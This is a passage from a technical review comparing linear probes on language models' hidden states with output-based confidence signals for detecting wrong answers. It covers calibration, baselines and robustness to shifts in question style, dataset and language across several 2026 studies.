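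Kumaran also trained two linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B, reading the position just after the answer to multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions. One predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, the choice the model made later, although the model had not yet seen the prompt offering that choice. The other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as stated confidence and token probabilities combined. That score is close to the 0.704 that Xi and colleagues' probe reached on open-ended SimpleQA questions, so even a probe can extract little information about correctness on questions this obscure.

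The cosine between the two probes' weights was −0.01, but this figure is open to the same objections as Miao and Ungar's. Kumaran also compared two directions in the hidden states, one from low to high stated confidence and the other from low to high token probability. In Gemma 4 31B, the cosine between them was 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that best predicted the choice, but in Gemma 3 27B it reached about 0.80. Stated confidence may therefore be more closely tied to the evidence for an answer in some models than in others.

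A related study suggests that hidden states also contain more information about a model's verdict on its own answer than its stated confidence does. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B checked its answers to 7,227 trivia questions. Its stated confidence was a fairly good guide to whether the answers were correct (AUROC 0.74, ECE 0.13). A probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would then approve it, with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probability and actual correctness.

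The model approved 68% of its wrong answers, so a probe trained on the model's verdicts would learn to approve those answers too. A probe trained on graded answers isn't trained to repeat these errors, but Lu's tests showed that it can still end up following the model's judgement when that judgement usually matches the grades.

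## Whether a probe adds to output signals given the same labels

Most of the comparisons so far gave the probe thousands of correctness labels and the prompted score none. The probe's lead could therefore come from the hidden states, the labels or both. Anyone with enough labels to train a probe could instead use them to improve an output signal, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

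Recalibration alone could not have closed the ranking gap on TriviaQA. But the same labels could train a classifier on several output signals, or on the text of the question and answer, and such a classifier might rank answers as well as a probe does.

A fair test can ask whether a probe beats the best classifier built without hidden states, or whether it improves that classifier when the two are combined. If $S$ stands for the output signals and $H$ for the probe's score, the improvement is

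$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

where $S + H$ is a classifier that uses both. A strong probe can have a $\Delta$ near zero if it repeats what the output signals already contain. A weaker one can have a large $\Delta$ if it catches errors that they miss.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | How to build it | What a probe's lead over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated output score | Fit Platt scaling or a threshold to one score | The score only had the wrong scale |
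| Supervised combination | Train a classifier on several output signals | The labels alone made the difference |
| Text-only classifier | Train on words, length and format | The probe only detects what right answers look like, or which questions are easy |
| Randomly initialised model | Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model | Any large set of numbers computed from the text would do |

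The untrained copy has the same layers as the real model but random weights. Different texts still produce different hidden states in it, so a probe can detect a text's length or whether it contains certain words. If that probe has an AUROC above 0.5, the text contains clues about whether the answer is right that don't depend on what the real model learned.

A text-only classifier can take the answer, the question or both as input. If it is given only the question, it measures how hard that kind of question is. A later section discusses this control for medical images.

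### Recalibration and the calibration gap

Recalibrating the output score takes the least work of these baselines, and it can remove a probe's advantage in calibration. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared two probes with four output signals from Qwen3.5-9B. Before recalibration, the linear probe had an ECE of 0.141, and the output signals ranged from 0.130 to 0.629. After Platt scaling, the probe's ECE was 0.072, and all four output signals were between 0.016 and 0.037.

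The linear probe still had the best Brier score, 0.184 compared with 0.187 for the best output signal. Since the probe's calibration was worse, it must have separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. A margin of 0.003 is too small to justify much extra engineering.

Shi and colleagues also warn that ECE after recalibration can look better than it is. When they fitted one curve to all tasks together for the outputs of three models accessed through commercial services, overall ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Overconfidence on one task had cancelled underconfidence on another in the overall figure, which doesn't help someone who uses the model for only one task.

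### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much a single fitted number can recover. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added negation or two swapped terms.

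The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, and each answer was right only if the conclusion was valid. Predicting validity was therefore the same as predicting correctness. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The items came from 30 logical structures, and every test used a structure absent from the training data, so the probe was not just recognising familiar arguments.

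This looks like strong evidence of knowledge that only a probe can reach. But the model's own logits contained most of it. The logit margin is

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

and the model answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero. Applying the logistic function to $m$ gives P(True). The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. The trouble was that all the margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

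Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the threshold from zero to about 2.93, fitting it on 29 structures and testing on the remaining one. A margin of 2 (a P(True) of 0.88) then counts as a NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, so the correction required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.4%), mainly because it shifted the margins to centre on zero.

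The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, still more than the repaired output did. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its answers were 90.2% accurate, which removed that advantage too.

The gap in ranking narrowed in larger models:

| Model | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
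| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

There was little room for a gap larger than 0.008, because the margin put only about 2% of pairs in the wrong order at 8B. The probe put about 1.1% in the wrong order. At 4B, the model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe reached the right verdict on 63% of them. Its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it also disagreed with about 30 of the model's right answers. A reviewer who checked every disagreement would therefore see about 82 answers, of which 52 were wrong. Villuri and colleagues do not report how many errors a reviewer would find by instead checking the 82 answers with margins closest to the threshold. That comparison would show whether the probe is worth having.

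### Wrong threshold, missed signal or no signal

Comparing the margin with the probe can show why a model's answers are uninformative. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | A fitted threshold |
| Signal missed by the output | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to hidden states |
| No signal | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

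Real results can fall between these cases. The logic problems mostly illustrate a wrong threshold, with a small part of the signal missing from the output. To look for the other cases, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the same 0.6B model whether the ant ended at a given position. The false positions were true endpoints of other paths, so nothing about a position alone could show that it was false. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so part of a weak signal was missing from the output. On paths of four to six steps, the figures were 0.538 and 0.581, so the probe did little better than chance even with 1,600 training examples.

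No threshold can correct a reversed signal. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC as low as 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every pair of answers backwards. Platt scaling could correct this because it can fit a negative slope, but it would need labelled answers to the same prompt.

These tests used synthetic problems with one-word answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. One-word answers are also unusually favorable to output signals, because a single pair of logits determines the whole decision.

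### When the text is enough

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions instead of judging given ones. On this task, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, did as well as a probe or better. When correctness labels came from keyword matching, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models graded the answers strictly, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model, and the probe 0.818. Combining hidden states with the text features did not improve the results.

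The reason is that these small models usually failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without looking inside the model. The result may not carry over to models that write complete, well-formed wrong answers, but it does show that a high AUROC on generated text is not by itself evidence that hidden states are useful. The labels also matter, since keyword matching marked 15.7% of the conclusions as right and strict grading marked only 5.5%.

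Some popular benchmarks are built in a way that hints at which answers are right. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined four that put both a right and an invented answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a measure of text similarity between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any language model. A probe reached 0.96 there, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

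SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states, did better than output signals on HaluBench, a set of 500 freely written answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.76 for a classifier trained on token probabilities with the same labels and 0.77 for text similarity. On RAGTruth, where answers must be faithful to source documents, SAPLMA and the token-probability classifier were both near chance.

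In Kirin's logic puzzles, wording could also explain the probe's success within puzzles, though difficulty could not. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt in 75% of the 73 pairs, about the same as the probe. Across puzzles, adding hidden states to wording and difficulty raised AUROC by only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050.

Other work has found similar results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted right answers 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from prompt features, a gain within the noise between test folds. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that two probes did worse than a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs.

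The hidden states may still contain information about whether an answer is right. They encode the text, so a probe may be using the same clues as the text classifier. But a probe that only matches the text classifier has no advantage in accuracy, and the text classifier also works on models whose hidden states are unavailable.

### Adding a probe to everything else

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured $\Delta$ most directly, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They trained one classifier on each of five kinds of information: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. They trained another classifier to combine the five scores, then added a probe's score as a sixth input, using the same labels and test answers.

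In one task, the models had to recall the catalogue identifier of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | AUROC without probe | AUROC, probe alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
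| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

How well a probe does on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the output signals. On recall, the probe looked excellent alone but added only 0.002 to 0.004. On multiple choice, it looked weaker alone but added 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama.

One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, and adding the probe removed between 14% and 17% of these errors in all four rows. The tasks therefore differ less than their AUROC gains do, because the recall baseline was already close to 1 and had little room to improve.

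The recall task also used an unusual label: Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if its identifier did not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct. Predicting this label is easier than judging whether an answer is right. The same identifiers could also appear in training and test answers, which let a classifier learn particular invented ones. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

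The gain also depended on how much of the model's answer the baseline included. Llama tended to explain its choice, while Qwen usually gave only a letter. When the baseline for Llama included only the text of the chosen option, the probe added 0.060. Including the full explanation reduced this to 0.039, so the simpler baseline made the hidden states look about 50% more valuable.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

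Average gains may not show what happens among confident answers, which users are least likely to check. Wang studied such answers using questions about company filings from two datasets, FinQA and TAT-QA, and counted an answer as confident if all eight resampled answers agreed. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

The main baseline was a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. It combined four output signals, including token log-probabilities and P(True). The table gives AUROC for all answers and for confident answers only.

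| Dataset and model | All, outputs | All, probe | Confident, outputs | Confident, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.646 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.642 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.617 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.602 | 0.684 |

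Among confident FinQA answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.16 higher than that of the output combination, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero for all three models. Labels alone cannot explain this lead, since both methods had them. The lead was largest for calculation errors and wrong signs, where the probe had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the output combination. Removing refusals changed the probe's lead over the best single output signal by about 0.01.

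The TAT-QA results are weaker. Over all answers, the probe and the output combination scored about the same. Among unsure answers, where at least one sample disagreed, the output combination scored higher for all three models. The probe scored higher among confident answers, but each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, and for two models the interval for the probe's lead over the best single output signal included zero. A probe trained on one dataset also lost accuracy on the other.

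The text accounts for part of the probe's performance on FinQA. A probe on a randomly initialised model had an AUROC of 0.625 over all answers, higher than the 0.605 of the best token log-probability score for Qwen3-8B. Probes on the real model's input layer did somewhat better. The full probe was clearly better than either, so the trained layers contribute something. But Wang did not test a classifier trained on the text of the answers, so it is unclear how much of the probe's lead among confident answers such a classifier would match.

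Much of that lead was available before the model wrote anything. A probe on the last token of the prompt had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.73 among confident FinQA answers. It cannot have detected a mistake in the calculation, so it must have relied on which questions the model tends to get wrong. Reading the answer added about 0.04 to the AUROC for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama.

### Errors caught by a limited review

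Restricting the test to answers that the model repeats puts the output signals at a disadvantage. Self-consistency gives all these answers the same score, so its AUROC on them must be 0.5, and related signals vary less than usual. Restricting the test to answers with high probe scores would put the probe at a disadvantage in the same way. Over all FinQA answers from Llama, self-consistency was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.820 compared with the probe's 0.764, though it required eight more generations per question.

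Wang also ran a test that avoids this problem. Each method ranked all the FinQA answers by how doubtful they looked, and a reviewer checked the most doubtful 20%. Checking a random 20% would catch about 20% of the errors.

| Model | All errors, outputs | All errors, probe | Confident errors, outputs | Confident errors, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 38% | 11% | 26% |
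| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. At Qwen's rates, reviewing 200 answers would catch 135 errors with the probe and 114 with the output combination. The error rate among the other 800 answers would be 20.6% with the probe and 23.3% with the output combination. The extra 21 errors are worth catching, but neither ranking makes the unreviewed answers safe to accept.

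The probe's advantage was greater for confident errors, where it held for all three models. For Llama, the probe caught more confident errors than the output combination but no more errors overall, so it must have missed other errors that the combination caught. A two-stage policy used part of the budget on the answers that were most doubtful according to the output signals and the rest on those with the lowest probe scores. It did not reliably beat the probe alone.

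### The more confident half of judgements

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran a broader test with a weaker baseline in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They mainly study false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. They asked 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters whether claims were true, and compared the probability each model gave to "Yes" with trained probes.

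About four-fifths of the difference in false agreement between outputs and probes came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes", much as in the 0.6B model. Using outputs and each model's own threshold, pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. This fell to 13.3% when Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that the outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did. With the probes, the rate was 9.1%.

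To check whether the probes captured information that the outputs did not, Gorbett and colleagues selected the half of the claims on which each model's probability of "Yes" was furthest from 0.5. The table shows how much a logistic probe's AUROC exceeded the output's for the median model.

| Dataset | Confident judgements that were wrong | Median lead of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | 0.30 |
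| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | 0.13 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 17% | 0.12 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 18% | 0.07 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | 0.02 |

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful where models are often confidently wrong. The results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation, but those on RTE do not. The RTE results are noisy, however, because the dataset has only 277 items.

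Only the probes learned from labels. Gorbett and colleagues argue that labels would not help a single probability, because recalibration only moves its threshold. That is true for a fixed set of claims, but here the uncorrected probability also determined which claims counted as confident. If a model leans strongly towards "Yes", the claims furthest from 0.5 are mostly those with the highest probabilities, so the claims it most clearly rejects are excluded from the test. Centring the probabilities before selecting claims would keep both extremes and probably improve the output's AUROC.

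Some of the largest leads also reflect a very poor output signal. GPT-J 6B, an old base model, had a lead of 0.54 on simple facts. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the output signal scored at most 0.46, which is worse than guessing. For Llama 405B, the lead was at most 0.06 on any dataset. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had leads of 0.31 to 0.42 on the four datasets where it was tested. Qwen was prompted without a chat format and with reasoning switched off, and this unfamiliar setup may have made its output signal worse.

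### Do these results conflict?

The gap of 0.008 on logic problems is compatible with the lead of 0.16 on financial questions because the two tests differ. The 0.008 covers all items in a task where one pair of logits expresses the whole judgement. The 0.16 covers only answers that the model repeats, after a written calculation that can go wrong at any step. A high probability for the final number mainly shows that it follows from the text before it, which may contain the mistake.

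Results on all answers vary less. In Wang's experiments, adding the probe to the output signals raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and by 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA. Li and colleagues measured multiple-choice gains of 0.03 and 0.04, which fall in the same range even though their baseline also included the text. So adding hidden states usually improves the ranking a little, and the improvement can be larger among confident answers.

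The evidence for that larger improvement comes mainly from one dataset, and no study here tested it against a baseline that included both output signals and the full text. Someone with labelled answers can run this test by training one classifier on the output signals and text, and a second on the same inputs plus the probe's score. They can then compare the classifiers' error rates when each accepts the same number of its highest-scoring answers. Selecting answers separately for each classifier avoids the bias that comes from judging both on answers selected using one signal.

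## When a probe stays calibrated on new kinds of question

A probe learns its weights and scale from one set of questions but is used on others. Patients write differently from exam authors, and a new dataset may cover other subjects or use harder wrong options. On new questions, the probe may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, or it may still rank them well but give scores that no longer match the model's accuracy. A few hundred labels can usually correct the scale, but fixing the ranking requires retraining the probe or using a different signal.

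### What a shift does to the scores

A linear probe's score is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Suppose that new questions move every hidden state by the same vector $d$, perhaps because they are all in another language. The score becomes

$$\sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h + d) + b\bigr) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b + w \cdot d)$$

The extra term $w \cdot d$ is the same for every answer, so it changes the scores but not their order or the AUROC. If $w \cdot d = 2$, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.88 and 0.8 becomes 0.97. Platt scaling can undo this shift with its intercept.

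The ranking fails when the probe's weights no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, the probe may have learned to score longer answers higher because right answers happened to be longer in the training data. If right answers are not longer in the new data, rescaling the scores cannot fix the ranking.

A change in the model's accuracy affects the scale in some cases but not in others:

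- If $\Pr(\text{right} \mid h)$ stays the same, a calibrated probe remains calibrated. Harder questions simply produce more of the hidden states that go with errors, so the scores fall by themselves.
- If $\Pr(h \mid \text{right})$ and $\Pr(h \mid \text{wrong})$ stay the same and only the proportions change, the scores need the base-rate correction given earlier.

The base-rate correction would do harm in the first case, because it would lower scores that had already fallen. Choosing a correction therefore requires comparing the scores with graded answers, not just knowing the new accuracy.

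### Telling the two failures apart

One can check a probe on a new kind of question by grading a random sample of the model's answers as right or wrong. A gap between the probe's average score and the model's accuracy shows that the scores are too high or too low overall. A fall in AUROC suggests that the probe has become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. One can then fit Platt scaling on half of the sample and compute the Brier score on the other half. If the recalibrated scores do no better than a constant equal to the base rate, the probe is of little use on these questions.

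Checking the scale of a probe's scores takes fewer labels than checking how well they rank answers. With 100 labels, the intercept has a standard error of about 0.22 when the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.2. An error of that size moves a score of 0.8 by about 0.04. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.034, so a sample of that size is large enough to detect a drop of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.

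AUROC can also fall because the new questions are more alike in difficulty, even if the probe works as well as before. Training a second probe on the new questions shows how much better the ranking could be. If there are too few labels to train one, P(True) on the same answers is a useful comparison.

Without correctness labels, a probe's scores can't show whether it is still calibrated on new kinds of question. A lower average score may correctly reflect harder questions, or it may be a shift like the one above.

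### Medical exam questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separately varied the style, specialty and source of medical questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet writing. In clinical shorthand, a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

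Mishra and colleagues gave the resulting 4,000 items to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model whether the supplied answer was medically correct, and used a linear probe that took the hidden state at the last token of the question as input. They trained the probe on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100. For the specialty test, they trained new probes on seven specialties and tested them on eight others.

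| Test data | Mean AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.775 | |
| Patient style | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Casual style | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| Unseen specialties | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The drop for unseen specialties is measured from those probes' own baseline of 0.784. The average drop across the three new styles was a little under 0.10, and it was 0.079 when Gemini 3 Flash rewrote a smaller set. On 84 questions that real patients posted online, the textbook probe had an AUROC of 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models.

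Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style matters much less than a change of dataset, but this conclusion depends on how they chose the layer. For the style results, they used the test answers to pick the best layer for each style, which a real user could not do. For MMLU-medical and MedMCQA, they kept the layer that worked best on textbook items. When they applied the same rule to the styles, the average drop grew to 0.160, which is larger than the drop on MMLU-medical.

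Part of the loss on new datasets may also come from the rewriting. Sonnet tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten items, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA text. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original wording had an AUROC of only 0.653, about the same as the main probe's result on MMLU-medical. When Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions together with their answers, the unchanged MedQA probe reached 0.727.

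Question format does not explain the low score on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its short questions as patient cases without changing the answers, and the AUROC was still only 0.559. They suspect that MedMCQA's wrong options are harder to tell from the right ones, but they did not test this directly.

Training on more varied text helped. A probe trained on the same number of items, spread equally over the four styles, gained 0.061 on average in the three non-textbook styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook items. On clinical shorthand, a simpler classifier, whose weights are the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, had an AUROC 0.070 higher than the logistic probe's. This suggests that the logistic probe had partly fitted details of the textbook items.

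### A scale that was wrong from the start

The probe was poorly calibrated even before any change of style, with a raw ECE of 0.231 on textbook items. On the other three styles its raw ECE was between 0.356 and 0.400, and the average over all four was 0.341. The likely cause is the kind of overfitting described earlier. The probe had 800 training items, while the hidden states contained 2,304 to 4,096 numbers, and the penalty was fixed at $C = 1$ rather than tuned for calibration. Many raw scores were close to 0 or 1.

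Platt scaling reduced the average ECE to 0.135, and to 0.086 on textbook items. Mishra and colleagues note that only one of the 16 combinations of model and style then fell below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But each of these figures comes from just 100 items, and even a perfectly calibrated score has an expected ECE of about 0.1 when 100 items are spread equally over ten bins. The recalibrated figures are therefore too noisy to show how much error remained. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function, reduced the average only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set.

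The best cutoff for separating right from wrong answers also changed with question style. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.64 on textbook items, 0.97 in patient style, 1.00 in clinical shorthand and 0.04 in casual style. These cutoffs are optimistic because they were chosen on the test items. Keeping a cutoff of 0.5 in the three new styles lowered accuracy by only three to six percentage points, because so many scores were near 0 or 1. A rule that accepts answers scored above 0.95 would be affected much more, because the chance that an answer scored 0.97 is right differs between styles.

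### The probe only matched P(True)

Averaged over styles, the probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than self-consistency with three extra samples, and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than token entropy. These are weak baselines for this task because, as described, both measure the model's confidence in its yes-or-no verdict, which can be just as high when it judges a false statement false as when it judges a true one true.

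P(True) is a closer comparison for the probe because it reads the probability of "Yes" from the same prompt. The probe scored 0.05 higher than P(True) on Gemma 2 2B and 0.04 higher on Gemma 3 4B, but the two tied on Llama 3 8B and were within 0.01 of each other on Qwen2.5 7B. P(True) also lost less when the style changed, 0.063 on average, and it needed no labels. Mishra and colleagues therefore found no ranking advantage that would justify training a probe for the two larger models. They did not report P(True)'s calibration.

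### What the most confident errors looked like

For Llama 3 8B, Mishra and colleagues examined the probe's most confident errors by hand and sorted eight per style into three patterns.

**Contradictory certainty** accounted for 11 of the 32 errors. For example, on a question about p-values, the probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling made these scores less extreme (0.795 and 0.249), but the wrong answer still scored higher.

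Fourteen errors were **plausible answers to a different case**. In one, a 62-year-old patient had worsening pain in the finger joints from osteoarthritis. The wrong answer was that the immune system was attacking the cartilage, which would fit rheumatoid arthritis, and the probe scored it 1.000. This was the most common kind of error in both patient and casual style, making up five of the eight errors in each.

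In seven errors, the probe **rejected right answers phrased as negations**. For example, the right answer to one question was that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely to be the causative agent". The probe scored this answer 0.000, probably because most right answers in its training data were affirmative.

More training examples with negated right answers might help with the last pattern, though nobody tested that here.

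These results come from statements supplied to the model, half of which were right by design. They do not measure how well a probe catches the model's own errors, which are probably harder to detect.

### A probe trained in French

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested a probe on the model's own answers in languages the probe had not been trained on. They had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B answer translated versions of short factual questions from MKQA and exam questions from Global-MMLU, which they converted to open-ended form. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers and agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample.

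Their probe does not read a single layer. It learns a weighted average of all layers and applies a linear classifier to the result. After training on French answers alone, it gave the following results for Qwen3 8B, reading the last token of the answer:

| Language | MKQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Global-MMLU accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
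| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The table shows both failures. On MKQA in Japanese, the probe's ranking of answers got much worse. Its AUROC fell to 0.64, while a probe trained on Japanese answers reached about 0.87. ECE rose only from 0.12 to 0.16, so it barely reflects this problem. On Global-MMLU in Russian, AUROC fell by just 0.06 but ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.42, so the problem was mainly the scale of the probe's confidence scores.

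Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally worsened with linguistic distance from the training language, but they argue that calibration follows the difference in the model's accuracy between the two languages. That difference cannot explain the Russian result, because accuracy fell only from 27% to 22%, and the base-rate correction for that drop would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.43. An ECE of 0.42 requires a much larger shift, which Russian text may cause by moving the hidden states along the probe's weights, like the vector $d$ above. A fitted intercept could remove such a shift, but Kyriakou and colleagues left recalibration for future work.

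Probes that read the hidden state at the last token of the question, rather than the last token of the answer, were generally better calibrated in new languages but ranked answers less well. For Russian on Global-MMLU, reading at the question lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.21 and AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68. Removing the middle layers from the weighted average did the most harm, while removing later layers sometimes improved transfer, probably because later layers carry more information specific to French.

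The French probe was still far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.59 in Spanish, 0.61 in Russian and 0.72 in Japanese on MKQA. But the probe's calibration was mediocre in absolute terms. A baseline that used the training-set accuracy as its confidence in every answer had an average ECE of 0.04 on MKQA and 0.06 on Global-MMLU, though it could not rank answers. In Japanese, the model's token probabilities ranked MKQA answers with an AUROC of 0.81, much better than the transferred probe, so recalibrating them on a few Japanese labels would be a better choice than using the probe.

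### From trivia to other facts and to mathematics

Earlier work gave little reason to expect a probe to stay calibrated on new kinds of question. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence on models that did not reason before answering. Xi and colleagues report that Kapoor's group found that probes on an unchanged model generalised poorly, and trained a separate model to judge correctness instead.

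Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe did better when the new questions were also factual. It stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions even though Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 73% to 27%. This fits the case in which $\Pr(\text{right} \mid h)$ stays the same. The probe's scores had already fallen along with the accuracy, so a base-rate correction, which would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.12, would have made them too low.

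Training on correctness labels is not enough to produce this kind of transfer. Xi and colleagues also recalibrated the model's stated confidence on the 10,000 TriviaQA questions used for the probe. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA, as good as the probe's, but averaged 0.274 on the three other factual sets, where the probe averaged 0.056. A classifier that combined stated confidence with token probability, reasoning length and signs of hesitation did no better, averaging 0.332. The hidden states therefore contained information about the difficulty of new factual questions that these output signals lacked.

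On mathematics, the same probe still ranked answers well, but its scores were too low. Its ECE of 0.398 implies an average score of only about 0.55, although the model got 94% of the answers right. The base-rate correction would raise a score of 0.55 to 0.88, so the difference in accuracy could account for much, but probably not all, of the gap. Labels from the new task should correct most of the rest, although Xi and colleagues did not try this. At 94% accuracy, 200 graded answers contain only about 12 errors, which are enough to fit an intercept but too few to estimate the slope precisely.

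Performance fell less with a milder change in the questions. When Xi and colleagues moved their multiple-choice probe from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.828 and its ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089.

Probes can work on mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B's answers to 3,999 mathematics problems and tested it on harder competition problems. Its AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best-ranking output signal, and its ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best-calibrated one. Their forecasting probe also kept a small advantage over stated probabilities on news sources absent from its training data. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for stated probabilities, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, compared with 0.178.

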